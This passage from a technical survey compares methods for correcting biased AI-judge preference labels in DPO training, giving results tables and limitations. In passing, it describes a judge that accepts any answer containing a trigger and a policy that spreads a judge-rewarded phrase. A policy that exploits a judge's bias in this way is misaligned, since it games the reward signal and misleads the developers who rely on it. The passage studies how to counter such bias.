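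The film-review task used a 125-million-parameter model, 25,000 training reviews and 5,000 test prompts. The other two tasks used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For these, the main text gives the shares of labels that were flipped and restored, but not the number of pairs. A further dialogue experiment used labels from a real AI judge, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of random flips, and labels from the larger Qwen3-30B instead of human labels.

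The table gives win rates against the starting model for reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks. Temperature controls how random the policy's outputs are.

| Task | Source of wrong labels | Ordinary DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
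| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | Random flips | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | Random flips | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | Qwen3-1.7B | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

With random flips, debiased DPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap to training on trusted labels for reviews and for the low-temperature outputs, and slightly more than 100% at higher temperatures. With the real judge, Qwen3-1.7B, it closed 60% and 53%. The disagreement rates were similar, at 40% for the flips and 38% for the judge, so the number of errors probably doesn't explain the smaller benefit. However, the two dialogue experiments also used different answers and evaluators, which may explain part of the difference.

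The experiments with random flips provide little evidence about how well the method corrects systematic bias, its main purpose, because random flips don't consistently favor one kind of response. About a third of the labels in the mixture were wrong, which weakens the training signal without reversing it, and a smaller β might have recovered some of the lost performance. Chowdhury and colleagues derived a corrected loss for random noise that needs a flip rate but no human labels, and Xia and colleagues did not compare their method with it.

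None of the comparisons includes a policy trained only on the pairs with restored labels, so we can't tell how much the AI labels contributed. This omission is serious because the variance formula implies that with 40% random flips, the correction is noisier than the trusted labels alone, whatever the value of p. The large set may still help by showing the policy more prompts, which the formula doesn't account for.

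The real-judge experiment is closer to practice, but Qwen3-30B provides both its "human" labels and its final evaluation. The experiment shows that a small set of labels from a stronger model can shift a policy towards that model's preferences.

*DeDPO* (2026), a method for image generators, also subtracts an estimate of the error in artificial labels. The paper reports that policies trained this way matched or exceeded those trained entirely on human labels, across several diffusion models and artificial annotators.

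### Estimating win rates without a reward

Unlike debiased DPO, its companion method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. It directly maximises the probability that people would prefer the policy's output to the reference policy's, minus the usual KL penalty. At every step, the current policy generates new answers, the judge compares them with the reference policy's answers, and the small human-labelled set corrects the estimated win rate. The weights in this correction change with the policy.

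In theory, DIPO is also less sensitive to mistakes in the weights, because the lasting part of the error depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights. If both are 10%, their product is 1%. However, DIPO requires new answers and new verdicts throughout training.

On film reviews with flipped labels, DIPO raised the win rate from 79.9% to 87.4%, compared with 96.4% for trusted labels. The gain was much smaller in a summarisation experiment with two real judges that agreed on 78% of pairs. DIPO reached 79.0% at low temperature, against 77.6% for the uncorrected method, and 67.8% against 65.5% at high temperature. A simpler variant that uses a fixed dataset and does not correct for bias scored higher than DIPO at high temperature, at 74.6%.

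Xia and colleagues also tested DIPO+, a version of DIPO that gives the human labels extra weight. It beat DIPO in every comparison, by up to eight percentage points. This fits the suspicion that the human labels alone carry much of the useful information.

### Predicting which labels are wrong

Flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, needs no human labels beyond those already in the dataset. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair has its own flip probability ε, which they estimate from the answers' lengths, how predictable the answers are to the policy, and the difference in their implied rewards. For each pair, the loss then uses the earlier formula for random flips, ε + (1 − 2ε)p, where p is the policy's estimate of the true preference. If ε is above one half, the label can push the policy toward the answer it marks as worse.

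The labels for one kind of pair are not enough to determine both the true win rate and the flip probability. An answer that wins 74% of its comparisons might have a true win rate of 90% with 20% of labels flipped, or a true win rate of 10% with 80% flipped. FA-DPO relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. It fits the flip probabilities to what the policy has learned early in training, then alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip probabilities.

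Like RIME, the filter for robot preferences, FA-DPO may treat correct labels as errors if the policy learns the judge's bias early. Its features also ignore the order of the two answers, so it assigns the same flip probability to a given difference in length whether the longer or the shorter answer won. A judge biased towards length, however, makes most of its errors when the longer answer wins.

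The main test used UltraFeedback with simulated label flips. A program calculated each label's flip probability from the features and reversed the label if that probability exceeded 0.8. With 40% of labels reversed, the trained policy's implied reward ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the next-best method and 51.9% for DPO. The advantage in answer quality was far smaller. DeepSeek-V3, as judge, preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best competing method.

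Xu and colleagues also tested the method on a real judge's labels by training on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, without adding flips. Accuracy rose from 68.2% with DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO, but the win rate did not improve (66.9% against 67.0%). The test labels also come from GPT-4's ratings, restricted to pairs with a clear difference in score, so the higher accuracy could mean that FA-DPO removed random inconsistencies from GPT-4's judgements but kept its biases.

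### Error rates for each answer

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a few correct labels to estimate how often the judge errs on different kinds of answer. Their method works with single answers that the judge has marked good or bad. For each answer, a small network predicts two error rates: μ, the chance that a good answer is marked bad, and ν, the chance that a bad answer is marked good. The recovered label is

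(observed label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

with good as 1 and bad as 0. If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a "good" verdict becomes 1.17 and a "bad" one becomes −0.5. Averaged over the judge's possible verdicts, these values come to exactly 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

The method trains the network by comparing the recovered labels with the correct ones using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The difference is larger when the answers have different content or the labels differ. The network adjusts its error rates to reduce the total difference, so that an answer's recovered label becomes more like the correct labels of similar answers. A second network, the reward model, then trains on a loss corrected with these rates.

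Because ν can be high for long answers and low for short ones, CleanRM can represent a directional bias that FA-DPO's features cannot. But CleanRM divides by J from the previous section, calculated for one kind of answer. When both error rates are 0.45, J is 0.1 and the recovered labels are 5.5 and −4.5, so a few verdicts can dominate training. If the judge accepts every answer that contains a trigger, ν is 1 and J is zero or less. The method's guarantee excludes this case, and the labels for those answers contain no information to recover.

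Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the correct labels in each of three datasets and flipped some of the rest, with probabilities that varied from answer to answer. On HelpSteer, their reward model explained 34.3% of the variation in the correct labels (an R² of 0.343). The best competing method reached an R² of 0.291, and an uncorrected model scored −0.187, which is worse than always predicting the average. Assuming one error rate for all answers gave 0.100, so estimating separate rates accounted for a little under half of the improvement over the uncorrected model.

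The improvement carried over to trained policies. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 after training with CleanRM's reward model, compared with 0.749 for the best competing method and 0.665 without correction. All of these experiments used simulated errors, and on UltraFeedback the "correct" labels were GPT-4's scores.

### Naming the bias in advance

Bias-adjusted DPO takes the formula for directional bias and makes its weight b something to learn. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a separate weight:

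P(k prefers A) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + b_k × (f(A) − f(B)) )

The developer specifies the feature f, such as length or formatting, and a program measures it in every answer. Training fits the policy and the feature weights together, and the developer then discards the feature weights. When an answer is preferred partly because it has the feature, the feature's weight accounts for part of that preference, so the policy learns less from it. Counterfactual augmentation also starts from a specified feature, but it requires new training pairs.

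This method needs no correct labels, but it cannot distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a real advantage. In the running example, a longer answer that wins 57% of the time could have a reward gap of +0.28 and no bias, or a gap of −0.52 and a bias of 0.8. Both fit equally well, because the votes determine only how the annotators differ. By default, training starts with zero weights and the reference policy. In the experiments, the weights then accounted for most of the shared preference, so the policy showed the feature about as often as the reference policy did. A developer can also set a target rate for the feature.

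For the main test, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. The starting policy signed with a woman's name half the time. DPO raised this to 96%, while bias-adjusted DPO kept it between 54% and 55% in a model with 500 million parameters. Across two models and two features of the names, bias-adjusted DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. One weight shared by all annotators worked about as well as separate weights, since the policy isn't given the identity of the annotator behind each judgement.

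The researchers also used MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements by 227 human annotators. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and bias-adjusted DPO removed about half of that increase. A length penalty removed at least 77%, but the resulting policy preferred the shorter answer more strongly than the annotators' votes justified. Some of the extra length that remained with bias-adjusted DPO may be useful, but the experiment had no independent standard for measuring how much.

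When the researchers declared only one of the two name features, the policy still learned the other, and the correction worked less well even for the declared one. None of the annotators was an AI judge. The formula could be applied to a panel of AI judges by treating each judge as an annotator, but it still couldn't separate a preference that all the judges share from quality.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Errors in the main test | Main result |
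|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased DPO | Human labels for some pairs, and the weights | Random flips of 40% | Closes 77–92% of the gap for reviews and low-temperature outputs; 53–60% with a real judge |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict flips | Simulated flips of 40%, set by features | 70.8% accuracy, next best 54.1% |
| CleanRM | Correct labels for 5% of answers | Simulated flips at varying rates | R² of 0.343, next best 0.291 |
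| Bias-adjusted DPO | The biased feature, and a target rate if the default is wrong | Simulated annotators with planted biases | Removes 81–95% of the shift; about half of the added length with real people |

### When the human labels share the bias

Debiased DPO moves the policy towards the preferences in the small set of human labels, including any biases. In MultiPref, human annotators preferred an answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other about 73% of the time. If they supplied the small set, debiased DPO would train the policy to follow their preference for length instead of correcting it. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, human labels also failed to stop a reward model from favouring better-looking answers. A probe trained on human labels also learns the annotators' biases.

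Xia and colleagues define human preference as the goal, so their theory cannot account for this error. Their experiments also show that whether a judge counts as unreliable depends on the choice of standard. Qwen3-30B stood in for people in the debiased DPO experiment but served as the unreliable judge in the DIPO experiment, where gpt-oss-20b stood in for people.

Ferrara and colleagues say that choosing the target is a normative decision that cannot be settled using labels. They suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by annotators known to be unbiased. This would combine the two approaches, but someone would first have to check that those annotators are unbiased, for instance by testing them on counterfactual pairs.

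### Outputs missing from the small set

The weights in debiased DPO make the small set resemble the large one, but the policy's outputs after training may differ from both. A small set of 500 pairs contains 1,000 answers, and a phrase that appears in one answer in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from all of them. If the phrase is absent and the judge rewards it, the small set has no examples for correcting that error, and training on new outputs could spread the phrase as it spread "python" in the arithmetic experiments.

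DIPO partly addresses this problem by reweighting towards the current policy at every step, but reweighting can only raise the influence of answers that are already in the small set. Similarly, CleanRM's guarantee assumes that the correct labels include both good and bad examples of every kind of answer.

The direct remedy is to collect human labels on the policy's new outputs as training proceeds, choosing outputs that have become more common. Xia and colleagues list this kind of adaptive collection as future work.

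### Weights that grow out of control

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between two models multiply. If one model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the other, it gives the whole answer a probability about 17,000 times higher. For a pair of such answers, the weight is about 300 million. One pair could then outweigh the rest of the small set of human labels, and the correction would depend on one person's verdict.

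DIPO clips its weights to a fixed range, but the clipping never takes effect in Xia and colleagues' theory, which assumes that the probability ratios stay within limits. If clipping did take effect in practice, it would prevent one pair from dominating but leave the small set unrepresentative, and some of the judge's bias would remain.

The main experiments with debiased DPO do not test this risk, because the trusted labels covered a random sample of the same pairs the judge had labelled, which makes every weight 1. A developer can copy that design by asking people to label a random sample of the judge's own pairs instead of reusing an older human dataset. The weights are then unnecessary in debiased DPO, but DIPO still requires them because its policy moves away from the answers that people labelled.
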